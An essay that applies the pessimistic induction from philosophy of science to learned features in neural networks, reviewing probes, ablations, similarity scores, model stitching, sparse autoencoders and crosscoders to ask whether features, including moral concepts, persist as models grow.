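# Do Learned Features Survive as Models Grow? A Pessimistic Induction for Machine Learning and Its Bearing on Moral Concepts

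## The pessimistic induction and how it applies to learned features

The pessimistic induction is an argument in the philosophy of science against taking successful theories to be true. Scientists have rejected as false many past theories that predicted well, so, according to the argument, the predictive success of present theories is poor evidence that they are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* recounts that Leo Tolstoy and the editor Ferdinand Brunetière raised this worry in the 1890s, before it had its current name. They pointed to the short life of scientific theories to argue that science can at best predict.

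A similar argument applies to neural networks, the systems behind today's language models and image classifiers. A neural network learns from data to pick out properties of its input, called features, and uses them to produce its output. Because developers keep replacing networks with larger and more capable ones, researchers can now study the short history of these features much as historians study discarded theories. Newer networks may still use the features that older ones used, or they may do better without them.

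A learned moral concept is a feature, or a set of features, that tracks a moral distinction, such as whether an act is harmful or fair. It need not correspond to any moral fact. If useful features regularly appear and disappear as models improve, then the usefulness of moral features to current models is weak evidence that they correspond to anything beyond those models.

### The no-miracles argument and Laudan's reply

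Scientific realists hold that the best scientific theories are roughly true and that the unobservable things in them, such as electrons and genes, exist. Their main argument comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who wrote in 1975 that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". Satellite navigation, for example, relies on relativity, and it works. This is unsurprising if relativity is roughly true, but would be an astonishing coincidence if relativity were far from the truth.

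In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) separate two conclusions of this reasoning. The first is that successful theories are approximately true, and the second is that their terms, such as "electron", refer to things that exist. The second is more relevant to neural networks because a feature is more like a term than a whole theory.

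Reference is also where the best-known reply begins. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, pinned his opponents to four theses:

- R1: Theories in the mature sciences are typically approximately true, and newer ones are closer to the truth than older ones in the same field.
- R2: The terms in those theories refer to things that exist.
- R3: Later theories preserve the theoretical relations and the apparent referents of earlier ones.
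- R4: New theories do and should explain why their predecessors succeeded, so far as they did succeed.

He added the realists' claim that these four theses are the best explanation of why science works, and that its success therefore confirms them.

Laudan used two kinds of counterexample to argue against a link between success and truth. First, theories whose terms do refer have often failed. Most eighteenth-century chemists abandoned atomic theory because it worked so badly, and Alfred Wegener's theory of moving continents was unsuccessful for about thirty years before a heavily modified version became orthodoxy. Second, and more damaging, some theories succeeded although their central terms referred to nothing. Lavoisier, Laplace and others explained how heat is conducted and radiated by caloric, a fluid that supposedly made bodies hot. Chemists explained burning by phlogiston, a substance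 that burning bodies supposedly gave off. Physicists explained reflection, refraction and diffraction by an optical ether, the medium through which light supposedly travelled, and Augustin Fresnel used an ether theory to correctly predict a bright spot at the centre of the shadow of a circular disc. James Clerk Maxwell thought the ether better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in natural philosophy.

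Current physics and chemistry include none of the three. Laudan reasoned that a theory whose central terms refer to nothing cannot be approximately true in any sense a realist would accept, however well it predicts. His list has a dozen entries. He added that for every highly successful past theory whose terms we still believe refer, one could find "half a dozen" once successful theories whose terms we believe do not. He introduced that ratio with "I daresay" and gave no count to support it.

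How much the missing count matters depends on what the argument is used for. Read as a forecast, it is a simple induction from the falsity of most successful past theories to the conclusion that present ones are probably false too and that scientists will replace them. Putnam had described a "meta-induction" of this kind as a disaster for realists to avert. Mary Hesse supplied a principle for it, that our own theories are as open to radical conceptual change as past ones were. The forecast depends heavily on the six-to-one ratio, and critics have objected to it on grounds of sampling and base rates, and because it leaves out the evidence for present theories.

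Stathis Psillos instead reconstructed the argument as a challenge to the realist's inference from success to truth. Suppose that our current successful theories are close to the truth. Then the caloric and ether theories were not, because present physics denies that caloric and the ether exist. Yet those theories succeeded, so success does not depend on closeness to the truth, and the realist can no longer cite it as a reason to think current theories are close to the truth. This version does not imply that present theories are false or that anyone will replace them. It also fits Laudan's text better, since he set out to discredit the thesis that a theory with explanatory success is probably approximately true. On this reading, a handful of well-documented cases can weaken the realist's inference, provided that the false parts of the old theories contributed to their success, which selective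 realists deny.

For neural networks, the forecast would be an engineering claim that future models will lack the features of present ones. This matters to anyone who builds a monitoring tool around a feature of today's model. The challenge to the inference from success matters more for moral concepts, because it concerns what we can infer now from a feature's usefulness, whatever later models contain.

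### What a feature is

A neural network turns an image or a sentence into a long list of numbers and passes it through layers of simple units that each combine the numbers they receive and pass on a result. The numbers at each layer are the network's activations for that input. Kieval's *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* describes this process geometrically. Each input is a point in a space with many dimensions, and the layers move the points until, near the end, a simple boundary can separate one category from another. A feature is often a direction in such a space, and the farther an input lies along it, the more strongly the network registers the corresponding property.

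These features form without anyone specifying them in advance, as training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units until the outputs are right. Chris Olah and colleagues found that InceptionV1, an image classifier, had learned to detect windows, wheels and car bodies as steps towards detecting cars. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow this example.

Kieval notes that artificial neurons tend to be polysemantic, which means that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore posit features that lie behind the neurons, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi liken this to the way physicists posited subatomic particles. The comparison is apt, but it should worry a realist, because scientists also posited caloric, which turned out not to exist.

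To say that a network has a feature takes more than a correlation. Following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, Ayonrinde and Jaburi set three conditions, which the car example makes concrete:

- **Information.** The activations correlate with the property well enough for a simple classifier, a probe, to read from them whether a picture contains a wheel.
- **Use.** The network relies on that information, so that removing it makes the network worse at its task.
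- **Misrepresentation.** An experimenter can induce a mistake. Copying the wheel pattern into the activations for a picture of a boat should make the network more likely to treat the boat as if it had wheels.

For the induction, the most important condition on a feature is that the network uses it. A network may encode much information that does not affect its output, and if a later model lost that information, it would matter no more than a theory losing an idle hypothesis. From here on, "feature" refers only to something the network both encodes and uses.

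One could doubt that features are the right unit of analysis. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) defends the view that these models represent things largely as wholes, and that their capacity to represent does not break down into stable local parts. On the strict form of this view, a network that handles pictures of cars never had a wheel feature that could survive or be lost. The doubt has to be settled feature by feature. It is reasonable to treat a direction as a part with its own function if intervening along it changes one kind of answer and leaves most others alone, but if no such intervention works, there is no feature to count as kept or lost.

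### No-miracles arguments for AI

Philosophers at first took the success of machine learning as bad news for realism. In *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*, Hooker and Hooker (2017) saw neural networks as "naked prediction" that succeeds without any ontology (an account of what exists), and they thought anti-realism might triumph as a result.

In 2024 Darrell Rowbottom, William Peden and André Curtis-Trudel used the same success to argue the other way. A network is not a set of sentences, so it is awkward to call it approximately true. They put accurate representation where the older argument has approximate truth. (A map is not a sentence either, and it can be accurate.) Let $S$ stand for "the system is empirically successful", $A$ for "the system accurately represents its target", and $F$ for the relative frequency of success among AI systems of the relevant kind. The argument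 then runs:

1. $P(S \mid A, F)$ is high: an accurate system will probably succeed.
2. $P(S \mid \text{not-}A, F)$ is low: an inaccurate one probably will not.
3. Therefore $P(A \mid S, F)$ is high: a successful system is probably accurate.

The argument needs the frequency $F$ because the first two lines do not determine the third. Suppose that accurate systems succeed nine times in ten and inaccurate ones one time in ten. If half of all systems succeed, the share of accurate systems is $(0.5-0.1)/(0.9-0.1)=0.5$, and Bayes's theorem gives a successful system a 90 per cent chance of being accurate. If only one system in five succeeds, the share of accurate systems falls to an eighth, and a successful system's chance of being accurate falls to about 56 per cent. So the inference is stronger where success is common. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's shape from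 its amino acid sequence, shows the appeal of the first two lines, because it is hard to see how a system that misrepresented proteins throughout could get so many shapes right.

It may still be too strong to say that a machine represents anything, because on most accounts a representation is about something, and it is unclear what would make a pattern of numbers be about proteins. Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel (2026), in *Explaining AI's successes*, therefore conclude only that a successful network contains quasi-representations, which would count as representations if they had this aboutness. Their main example is GraphCast, an AI system for global weather forecasting. They claim that something inside it is related to the weather as a representation would be, but leave open whether it is about the weather. This weaker conclusion is easier to support and is compatible even with some forms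 of anti-realism.

Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel say that their argument has whatever force no-miracles reasoning has in the traditional case. If so, it should also face the same objections, the main one being Laudan's.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi make their own no-miracles argument for realism about the features inside a network. They also claim that as networks become better predictors, their explanatory structure is increasingly likely to capture the true structure of the world. They suggest that this could explain the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Minyoung Huh and colleagues, which holds that the representations in different networks grow more alike as the networks become larger and more effective. The claim about progress is very nearly Laudan's R1 with networks in place of theories, and something like R3 should follow from it. If better networks converge on the same structure, the good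 features of earlier networks should reappear in later ones. Evidence of large-scale feature loss would count against that, just as the ether counted against R3.

### Two objections to the AI version

Kieval argues that most networks do not represent their targets in the sense that matters to science. He takes a scientific representation to be one that lets people reason from the model to the world. On what he calls substantive accounts, a community of users has to map parts of the model onto parts of the target, as a physicist lets the length of an idealised pendulum stand for the length of a real one. Users of a generic network feed in data and read off a prediction without doing any such mapping.

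Deflationary accounts require only that inferences from the model to the world be properly justified. But in the most detailed of these accounts, the justification still includes giving the model's elements an empirical meaning, and that step is missing too. Kieval worries that dropping this requirement and letting any inference from one thing to another count would make the notion of representation trivial.

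He also thinks that probes and interventions on activations have the wrong goal. They can help explain a network by showing that it uses information about some property, but that doesn't give anyone a usable representation of the world. He proposes building theory into the network's design instead. AlphaFold 2, for instance, has constraints that make its estimated distances between amino acids obey the triangle inequality (no side of a triangle is longer than the other two together), as real distances must. Such constraints give scientists some reason to think that what the network learned is really there in the proteins. This approach helps little with morality, because a general-purpose language model has no moral theory in its architecture that could play the same role, and people disagree about which theory that would be.

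This counts against the 2024 argument, whose conclusion is that networks represent. It counts much less against the 2026 argument, because a quasi-representation requires only that a network's parts line up with something in the world, not that scientists can reason with them. The same is true of moral concepts, since a feature could pick out real harm even if no one had ever interpreted it.

In *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) challenge the word "success" instead. Philosophers distinguish prediction from accommodation. A theory predicts a fact if nobody constructed the theory to fit it, and accommodates the fact if somebody did. Only prediction would seem miraculous if the theory were false. Pizzochero and Ratti argue that most of a network's correct outputs are closer to accommodation, because training selected the network for patterns that new inputs share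 with the training data.

They trained an image network to recognise breast cancer metastases in lymph node tissue from one Dutch hospital. The chance that it ranked a random metastatic sample above a random healthy one was 0.98 on unseen slides from the same hospital and 0.94 on tissue from a second hospital, which prepares and stains its slides differently. They also measured how far each new sample lay from the training samples in the network's activations, from 0 (coincides with them) to 1 (wholly unlike them). At the second hospital the median distance was 0.11 for correct answers and 0.19 for wrong ones. The network tended to fail where the samples were least familiar, so its success there may be weaker evidence of prediction than it seems. They found similarly low distances for the correct answers of ESM-2, a protein model with 650 million parameters (adjustable numbers), on database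 entries created years after its training data.

Pizzochero and Ratti think the result leaves the defender of the AI argument with an unattractive choice. If success means novel prediction in the strict sense, networks hardly ever have it. If success means correct answers on unseen inputs, selection explains it and there is no miracle to account for. The second half of this seems too quick. Selection explains how engineers came to have a network that works, but not why that network works at a hospital it has never encountered. The obvious candidate is that it learned something common to metastases in both places. Pizzochero and Ratti concede this when they say that correct answers under changed conditions raise our confidence that a network has learned the intended pattern. Their objection still shows that some successes are better evidence than others. Success under familiar conditions is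 weak evidence, since a network that relied on one hospital's staining would do equally well there, but success after a real change of conditions is better evidence.

### The induction for machine learning

None of these authors draws the pessimistic conclusion for networks. A reconstruction in Laudan's manner would be:

1. Earlier models predicted well, and they did so with the help of certain features.
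2. More capable models abandoned or restructured many of those features.
3. The case for thinking that moral concepts in present models track something real rests on the same kind of evidence, namely that successful models have these features and use them.
4. Therefore the usefulness of these moral concepts is weak evidence that they track anything real.

Defenders of the no-miracles argument also accept the first premise, because their own argument needs it. The second premise is Laudan's historical premise, applied to features instead of theoretical terms. It is an empirical claim, and it is vague until someone specifies how many features, in which models, and what counts as "restructured". The third premise, that present features have no privilege over past ones, is related to Hesse's principle. The conclusion follows Psillos's reading. It leaves open the possibility that the moral concepts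 track something, and even that every later model will have them.

A defender may argue that the third premise does not apply to present models because they are so much larger and better than earlier ones. Realists similarly limited their theses to the "mature" sciences. Laudan answered that the ether theories belonged to mathematical physics, which Putnam himself counted as mature, and that the limit is empty if maturity just means that later theories preserve earlier ones. Likewise, if a model counts as large enough only once its features stop changing, then the claim that features persist in large models is true by definition and uninformative.

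The second premise needs the most care. Turnover is any change in features between an earlier or smaller model and a later or larger one, and different degrees of turnover support quite different conclusions. For example, a small image network might detect cars partly by their wheels, while a larger one detects cars better.

- **Relocation.** The larger network also has and uses a wheel feature, but in another layer, or along a direction that runs through many units instead of one. The content is the same and only the carrier differs.
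- **Restructuring.** The larger network has one feature for car tyres and another for bicycle wheels where the small one had a single feature for both. The content itself has changed. Merging two features, or generalising one, would also count.
- **Abandonment.** The larger network recognises cars by their outline and the road beneath them, and nothing that it uses corresponds to the old wheel feature.

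Where none of these occurs, and the later model has and uses a feature with the same content, the feature persists.

Relocation does not support the pessimist's argument. It is like translating a theory into another notation, which nobody would have counted as evidence against the ether. The argument needs either abandonment, the grade of change that most resembles what happened to phlogiston, or severe restructuring.

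Even abandonment falls short of what happened to phlogiston, because the chemists who gave up phlogiston concluded that it didn't exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related point about Hesse's argument, which requires newer theories to be incompatible with the older ones, not just different from them. A network can stop using wheels even though wheels exist. It may have found an easier cue. So an abandoned feature supports the induction only if there is independent reason to think that it never tracked what it seemed to track. For example, a tissue classifier could do well at one hospital by responding to the local stain. If a better network dropped that feature and stayed accurate at other hospitals, the change would show that the earlier success had depended on something other than cancer.

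Restructuring is harder to classify, and philosophers of science have argued over the corresponding case for more than a century. Maxwell's electromagnetic theory kept Fresnel's equations for reflected light but reinterpreted them in terms of an electromagnetic field instead of an ether. Henri Poincaré concluded that the equations had described real relations all along. Laudan replied to realists of his own day that preserving some of a theory's equations falls far short of preserving the theory when the things it was about have been abandoned.

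Whether a change in a learned feature supports the pessimistic induction depends on the case. If a wheel feature splits into tyres and bicycle wheels, the old feature was coarse, but it did pick out wheels. If it splits into wheels, clocks and dinner plates, the old feature had grouped things with little in common except roundness, and anyone who took it for a wheel detector was wrong. Only the second kind of split supports the pessimist. Telling the two apart requires comparing what the old and new features respond to and what the two networks do with them, not just counting how many features changed. The comparison also has to be good enough that failing to find the old feature in the new network is evidence that it is absent rather than missed.

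## How to tell whether two models share a feature

### Othello-GPT and probes

Othello is a board game in which two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight grid and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line. *Emergent World Representations* (2022), by Kenneth Li and colleagues, describes Othello-GPT, a small language model trained only on lists of legal moves, without the rules or any picture of a board. Li and colleagues found the state of the board in the model's activations, and when they altered this internal board, the model's predicted moves changed to match.

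They found the board with probes. A linear probe multiplies the activations $x$ at one layer by a matrix $W$ and converts the results into probabilities:

$$p(x)=\mathrm{softmax}(Wx)$$

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1. Researchers adjust $W$, without changing the model, until the most probable answer is usually right, and then test the probe on new games. A nonlinear probe replaces $W$ with a small neural network and can detect more complicated patterns.

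With the labels "black", "white" and "empty", linear probes got at most 75 per cent of squares right and nonlinear ones 98.7 per cent, so the model seemed to encode the board nonlinearly. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same trained model but labelled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe got 99.6 per cent of squares right at the best layer. A linear probe on an untrained network got only 37 per cent right, so the model had learned to represent the board.

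The colour labels failed because a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. To recover its colour, a probe must combine ownership with whose turn it is, and no weighted sum can do that. A probe would score roughly the same 75 per cent if it recognised empty squares and guessed the colour of each disc, since about half the squares are occupied on average during a game.

The model's weights were the same in both studies, and only the researchers' descriptions changed. If the descriptions had come from two different models, they would have looked like evidence of restructuring, with a linear code for ownership replacing a nonlinear code for colour. A probe can find only the property its labels specify, and only in a form it can detect, so a failed probe is weak evidence that a feature is absent. Successful probes on two models do show that both encode the property. Yuan and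 Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found very similar board features in seven language models they trained on Othello, from GPT-2 to the much newer Qwen2.5.

### Testing whether a model uses what it encodes

A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information. To test whether it does, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations, which should flip a disc on the model's internal board. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The intervention reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.72 to 0.10, which shows that the model uses these directions.

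A small model can encode an Othello board without using it to choose moves. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained Othello models with one to eight layers. Probes recovered the board from the single layer of the smallest model about as well as from the first layer of the larger ones, and the smallest model chose legal moves about 95 per cent of the time. But altering the board encoded in the smallest model did not change its moves to fit the new position, whereas the same intervention worked on a model with four layers. The board feature therefore persisted from the small model to the larger one if being recoverable by a probe is enough to count as a feature, but if the model must also use it, only the larger model had it.

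The effect of an intervention also depends on the layer. In the eight-layer model, interventions on the last two layers had no effect, although probes were near their most accurate there. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the model had already used the board state in its middle layers. A single failed intervention therefore does not show that a model ignores a feature.

A more general test is ablation, which means setting a feature's activation to zero and seeing what happens to the output. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, measure the result with an indirect effect. They choose sentences with one right and one wrong continuation and compute

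$$m=\log p(\text{wrong})-\log p(\text{right}),\qquad \mathrm{IE}=m_{\text{ablated}}-m_{\text{original}}$$

Suppose that after "The keys to the cabinet", a model gives "are" a probability of 0.8 and "is" 0.1. Then $m=\ln(0.1/0.8)=-2.08$. If ablating a plural-noun feature changes the probabilities to 0.5 and 0.4, $m$ rises to $-0.22$, and the indirect effect is 1.86. The positive value means the feature was helping the model choose the right verb. In practice, Bayazit and colleagues approximate the effect from gradients (how sensitive the output is to small changes in each feature), which takes less computation than ablating thousands of features one at a time.

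An indirect effect of zero is harder to interpret. The feature may matter for some other task, or a second feature may carry the same information, so that the model can do without the first. Othello-GPT seems to have more than one way to find legal moves. From about the middle of a game, it often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, yet changing its internal representation of the board in these positions still changed its moves.

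### Similarity scores and model stitching

Probes and ablations test one feature at a time, and someone has to choose the feature. Similarity scores avoid this by comparing two layers as wholes. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced one of the most widely used scores, centred kernel alignment (CKA), and showed that it could match up layers in networks whose training had started from different random weights. The researcher runs the same $n$ inputs through both networks and records the activations in two tables, $X$ and $Y$, with one row per input and each column shifted to average zero. The simplest version is

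$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. As *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) explains, rotating the activations or rescaling them all equally leaves it unchanged. So if a feature moves to a different direction because the whole layer has rotated, CKA correctly treats this as no change in content.

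However, CKA can be higher between larger models even when their representations are no more alike. If $X$ and $Y$ contain unrelated random numbers and both have $d$ columns, the expected score is roughly $d/(n+d)$. With $n = 1{,}000$ inputs, that is 0.34 for layers 512 units wide and 0.80 for layers 4,096 units wide. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) analysed this effect of width and a second effect of depth in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Researchers often report the best score among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs, so a high score is more likely to occur by chance. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the rows of one table so that the inputs no longer corresponded, recomputed the score many times, and set the zero point near the top of the shuffled scores. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in scores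 like CKA disappeared. Networks still tended to agree on which inputs are near neighbours, though not on how far apart they are. This weakens part of the evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi tied to their claim about progress.

CKA can also be misleadingly low. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes how moving a single data point in one of two identical sets of activations can bring the score almost to zero without making the categories harder to separate. Even a perfectly calibrated score would be weak evidence about a particular feature, because a layer can keep hundreds of features and lose one with hardly any effect on the score.

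Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) join the early layers of one trained network to the late layers of another through a simple trainable layer and leave everything else fixed. If the combined network performs well, the late layers can use what the early layers supply.

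Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, use an affine map, a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift, to carry activations $h_A$ from a smaller language model $A$ to a larger model $B$:

$$h_A\mapsto h_AP+b$$

Researchers train a map from $A$ to $B$ to bring the mapped activations as close as possible to those $B$ produces for the same text. They also train a second map from $B$ to $A$, with a penalty if mapping activations to the other model and back doesn't recover the originals. The maps can also transfer individual features. To apply a probe from the small model to the large one, for example, researchers map the large model's activations into the small model's space and run the probe on the result. Chen and colleagues found that many probes still work after this transfer, which is good evidence that the large model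 still encodes the properties those probes detect.

Stitching can't always distinguish a feature that persisted from one that was restructured. If a larger network has separate features for car tyres and bicycle wheels, an affine map can send both to the small network's single wheel feature, and the stitch will work even though the content has changed. Transferring features from a small model can also show which ones the larger model kept, but it misses any the larger model added, because everything transferred from a model with, say, 512 dimensions occupies at most 512 dimensions of the larger model's space.

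### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces a list of candidate features without anyone naming them in advance. It rewrites a model's activations $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first step, the encoder, computes how strongly each dictionary entry is active, and $\sigma$ sets most of these values to zero. The second step, the decoder, multiplies each active entry by its direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results to get the reconstruction $\hat h$. Training minimises the reconstruction error $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$, usually with a penalty for using many entries at once. An entry describes something in the activations, but it may not correspond to a feature that the model uses. Ablation can help test whether it does.

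Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, point out that most work with SAEs has studied fully trained models. If researchers build a dictionary on the final model and then look for its entries in earlier versions, they can discover when each surviving feature appeared, but they can't find features that the model had and then lost. Similarly, a historian of chemistry who searched older books only for terms in a current textbook would learn when oxygen entered the literature but would never come across phlogiston. A history of features made this way is biased against the pessimist because it includes only features that survived.

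Building a separate dictionary for each model removes that bias but creates the opposite one. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They matched entries between the two dictionaries and counted a pair as shared if its encoder directions and its decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) The two dictionaries shared only 42 per cent of their 32,768 entries for Pythia-160M, an open language model with 160 million parameters, and 30 per cent of about 131,000 entries for Meta's Llama 3 8B. Many of the unshared entries had clear interpretations, so an interpretable entry will not necessarily reappear in another dictionary.

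The mismatch between two models should be measured against the mismatch between seeds on a single model. When Paulo and Belrose compared dictionaries trained on Pythia-160M from different seeds, 58 per cent of the entries had no match. A 60 per cent mismatch between two different models would be only two points higher, so it would not by itself show massive turnover.

The unstable entries also matter less than you would expect from their number. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. On average, an entry from one dictionary reappeared in another about 75 per cent of the time. Most entries recurred in nearly every run, while a smaller group recurred in almost none. (The figure is not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because Gerasimov and colleagues used a looser matching rule, a different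 model and smaller dictionaries.) The unstable group responded mainly to rare surface patterns such as word fragments and punctuation. Removing these entries hardly affected the model's predictions, even when, to allow for their rarity, the researchers removed four times as many of them as of the stable entries.

The individual unstable directions changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of the activation space. Similarly, two people can describe positions on the same field with no directions in common, if one uses north and east and the other uses north-east and north-west. Much of the apparent turnover in features between seeds probably comes from using different directions to describe much the same region.

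The size of the dictionary also affects which features it finds. In feature splitting, a general entry in a small dictionary may be replaced by several more specific ones in a large dictionary. In feature absorption, a specific entry responds in place of a general one in some cases. Paulo and Belrose give the example of an entry for words that start with L, which may fail to respond to "lion" because "lion" has its own entry. Both effects look like restructuring in the model but can arise when the model is exactly the same.

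A larger dictionary doesn't necessarily find more features either. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on points around a circle, which is a single feature with two dimensions. Larger SAEs divided the circle into shorter arcs, each with its own dictionary entry. In a simulation where one common feature could absorb entries in this way, a dictionary of 100 million entries found only 3 million features. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether this happens in real networks.

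Dictionaries from models of different sizes are harder to compare, because directions in spaces with different numbers of dimensions have no cosine similarity. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) instead pair entries that are active on the same words, then test whether the paired entries are arranged in similar ways. They discard pairs that respond mainly to things like punctuation, and keep only pairs whose strongest examples share a keyword. This filtering is reasonable for studying how matching features are arranged, but it makes the method unsuitable for measuring feature loss, because features without a good partner are removed before the score is computed.

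### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for several models, or for several checkpoints (saved copies of one model from different points in its training). This avoids both the search for survivors and the matching of separate dictionaries. For checkpoints $c$ with activations $x_c$, it computes

$$f=\sigma\Big(\sum_c W^{c}_{\text{enc}}x_c+b_{\text{enc}}\Big),\qquad \hat x_c=W^{c}_{\text{dec}}f+b^{c}_{\text{dec}}$$

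All checkpoints share the code $f$, which records how active each entry is on a given input. But each checkpoint has its own decoder, so an entry's direction and length (its norm) can differ between checkpoints. If an entry helps to reconstruct one checkpoint but not another, the sparsity penalty pushes its norm towards zero at the second. A norm near zero is therefore a sign that the feature is absent, while a norm that stays high as the direction changes is a sign that the feature has relocated.

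For two checkpoints, the relative decoder norm of entry $i$ is

$$r_i=\frac{\lVert W^{2}_{\text{dec},i}\rVert}{\lVert W^{1}_{\text{dec},i}\rVert+\lVert W^{2}_{\text{dec},i}\rVert}$$

Three invented entries show how it works:

| Entry | Norm at early checkpoint | Norm at late checkpoint | Relative norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.52 |
| Lost | 1.20 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| New | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

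Ge and colleagues tested whether the norm is a good sign that a feature is present. At each checkpoint, they trained linear probes to predict from the activations when an entry would be active. The probes' errors were lower where the norm was higher, with an average correlation of −0.87. Presence is still a matter of degree. In their design even an absent feature keeps a small positive norm, so they had to choose a cut-off (0.3) to say how long a feature lasted. Researchers have since used crosscoders to produce their most detailed record of features appearing and disappearing during training.

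The shared code makes it hard to recognise when a feature has been restructured. Suppose a wheel feature splits into one for tyres and one for bicycle wheels. The three are active on different images, so a crosscoder will tend to give them separate entries, which looks like one loss and two gains. The result would look the same if the model had lost the wheel feature and learned two unrelated ones. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) acknowledge a version of this problem in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. They can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active on different inputs.

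Minder and colleagues also found that crosscoders can make a feature look lost or gained when it was not. They studied the common type with an L1 penalty, which for each entry is its activity multiplied by the sum of its decoder norms, and identified two faults. In one, called complete shrinkage, one model encodes a feature more weakly than the other, and the penalty drives the weaker norm to zero. The feature is still in that model's activations, but it becomes part of the crosscoder's reconstruction error.

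In latent decoupling, different entries represent the same feature in the two models. Suppose that both models have the same wheel feature. One shared entry with a norm of 1 in each model adds $1+1=2$ to the penalty for each unit of activity. Two separate entries, each with a norm of 1 in one model and 0 in the other, together also add 2. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared entry, which is the correct description, and the separate entries look like one feature lost and another gained.

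To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues measured how much of a supposedly exclusive entry they could find in the other model's activations. They compared the base version of Google's Gemma 2 2B with the version trained for conversation. The L1 crosscoder classified 3,176 entries as exclusive to the conversational model, but most of them failed the test. A different training rule, BatchTopK, largely solved the problem. BatchTopK keeps only the most active entries across a batch of texts and puts no direct penalty on the norms.

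This also matters for tests of whether a model uses a feature. Bayazit and colleagues compare a feature's importance at two checkpoints by replacing the norms in the formula for $r_i$ with the sizes of the feature's indirect effects. This can reveal a feature that both checkpoints encode but only one uses. But their crosscoders use an L1-type penalty. If complete shrinkage wrongly sets a norm to zero at one checkpoint, ablating the entry there changes nothing, so the indirect effect is also zero. Both measures can then show a loss that never happened, so a reported loss is more convincing if a separate probe or a crosscoder with a different penalty also finds it.

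Even the better crosscoders leave a good deal out. Minder and colleagues replaced parts of the base model's activations with the corresponding parts from the conversational model to see which parts accounted for the difference in behaviour. Over full responses, the portion that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of that difference as all its dictionary entries together. A feature in that portion could be gained or lost without appearing in the dictionary.

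## Features gained and lost while one language model trains

A language model begins training with random weights and predicts text no better than chance. Training then changes the weights in many small steps, each based on a new batch of text. Pythia, a family of open models for research on training, includes 154 checkpoints of each model, from step 0 to step 143,000. Researchers can therefore look for features that a model had early in training and then kept or lost.

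### Features before and after step 1,000

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, which is about forty times larger. Their largest dictionaries had 98,304 entries for the smaller model and 32,768 for the larger one. They used 32 of the 154 checkpoints: all 20 from before step 10,000 and 12 from later in training.

Most entries belonged to one of two groups. Initialisation features were present at step 0. Their norms dropped and recovered around step 128, then slowly declined. Emergent features began to form at about step 1,000 and peaked at many different points after that. Ge and colleagues saw much the same pattern in two Pythia-160M models with different random starting weights and in a GPT-2 model, so it isn't specific to one run.

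Even a network with random weights has features, because the weights still turn different words into different activations. A dictionary can therefore find directions that respond to particular tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads). At step 0 these directions contribute nothing to successful prediction. If they later disappear, the model has lost something that it encoded but was not using, which does not support the pessimist's argument.

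Before step 1,000, the model improves quickly, although few emergent features have formed. Ge and colleagues think it is mostly learning how often each token occurs and how often one token follows another. Its predictions soon come close to matching these frequencies, and at about the same time its training loss (a measure of prediction error) approaches the lowest value a model could reach with such statistics alone.

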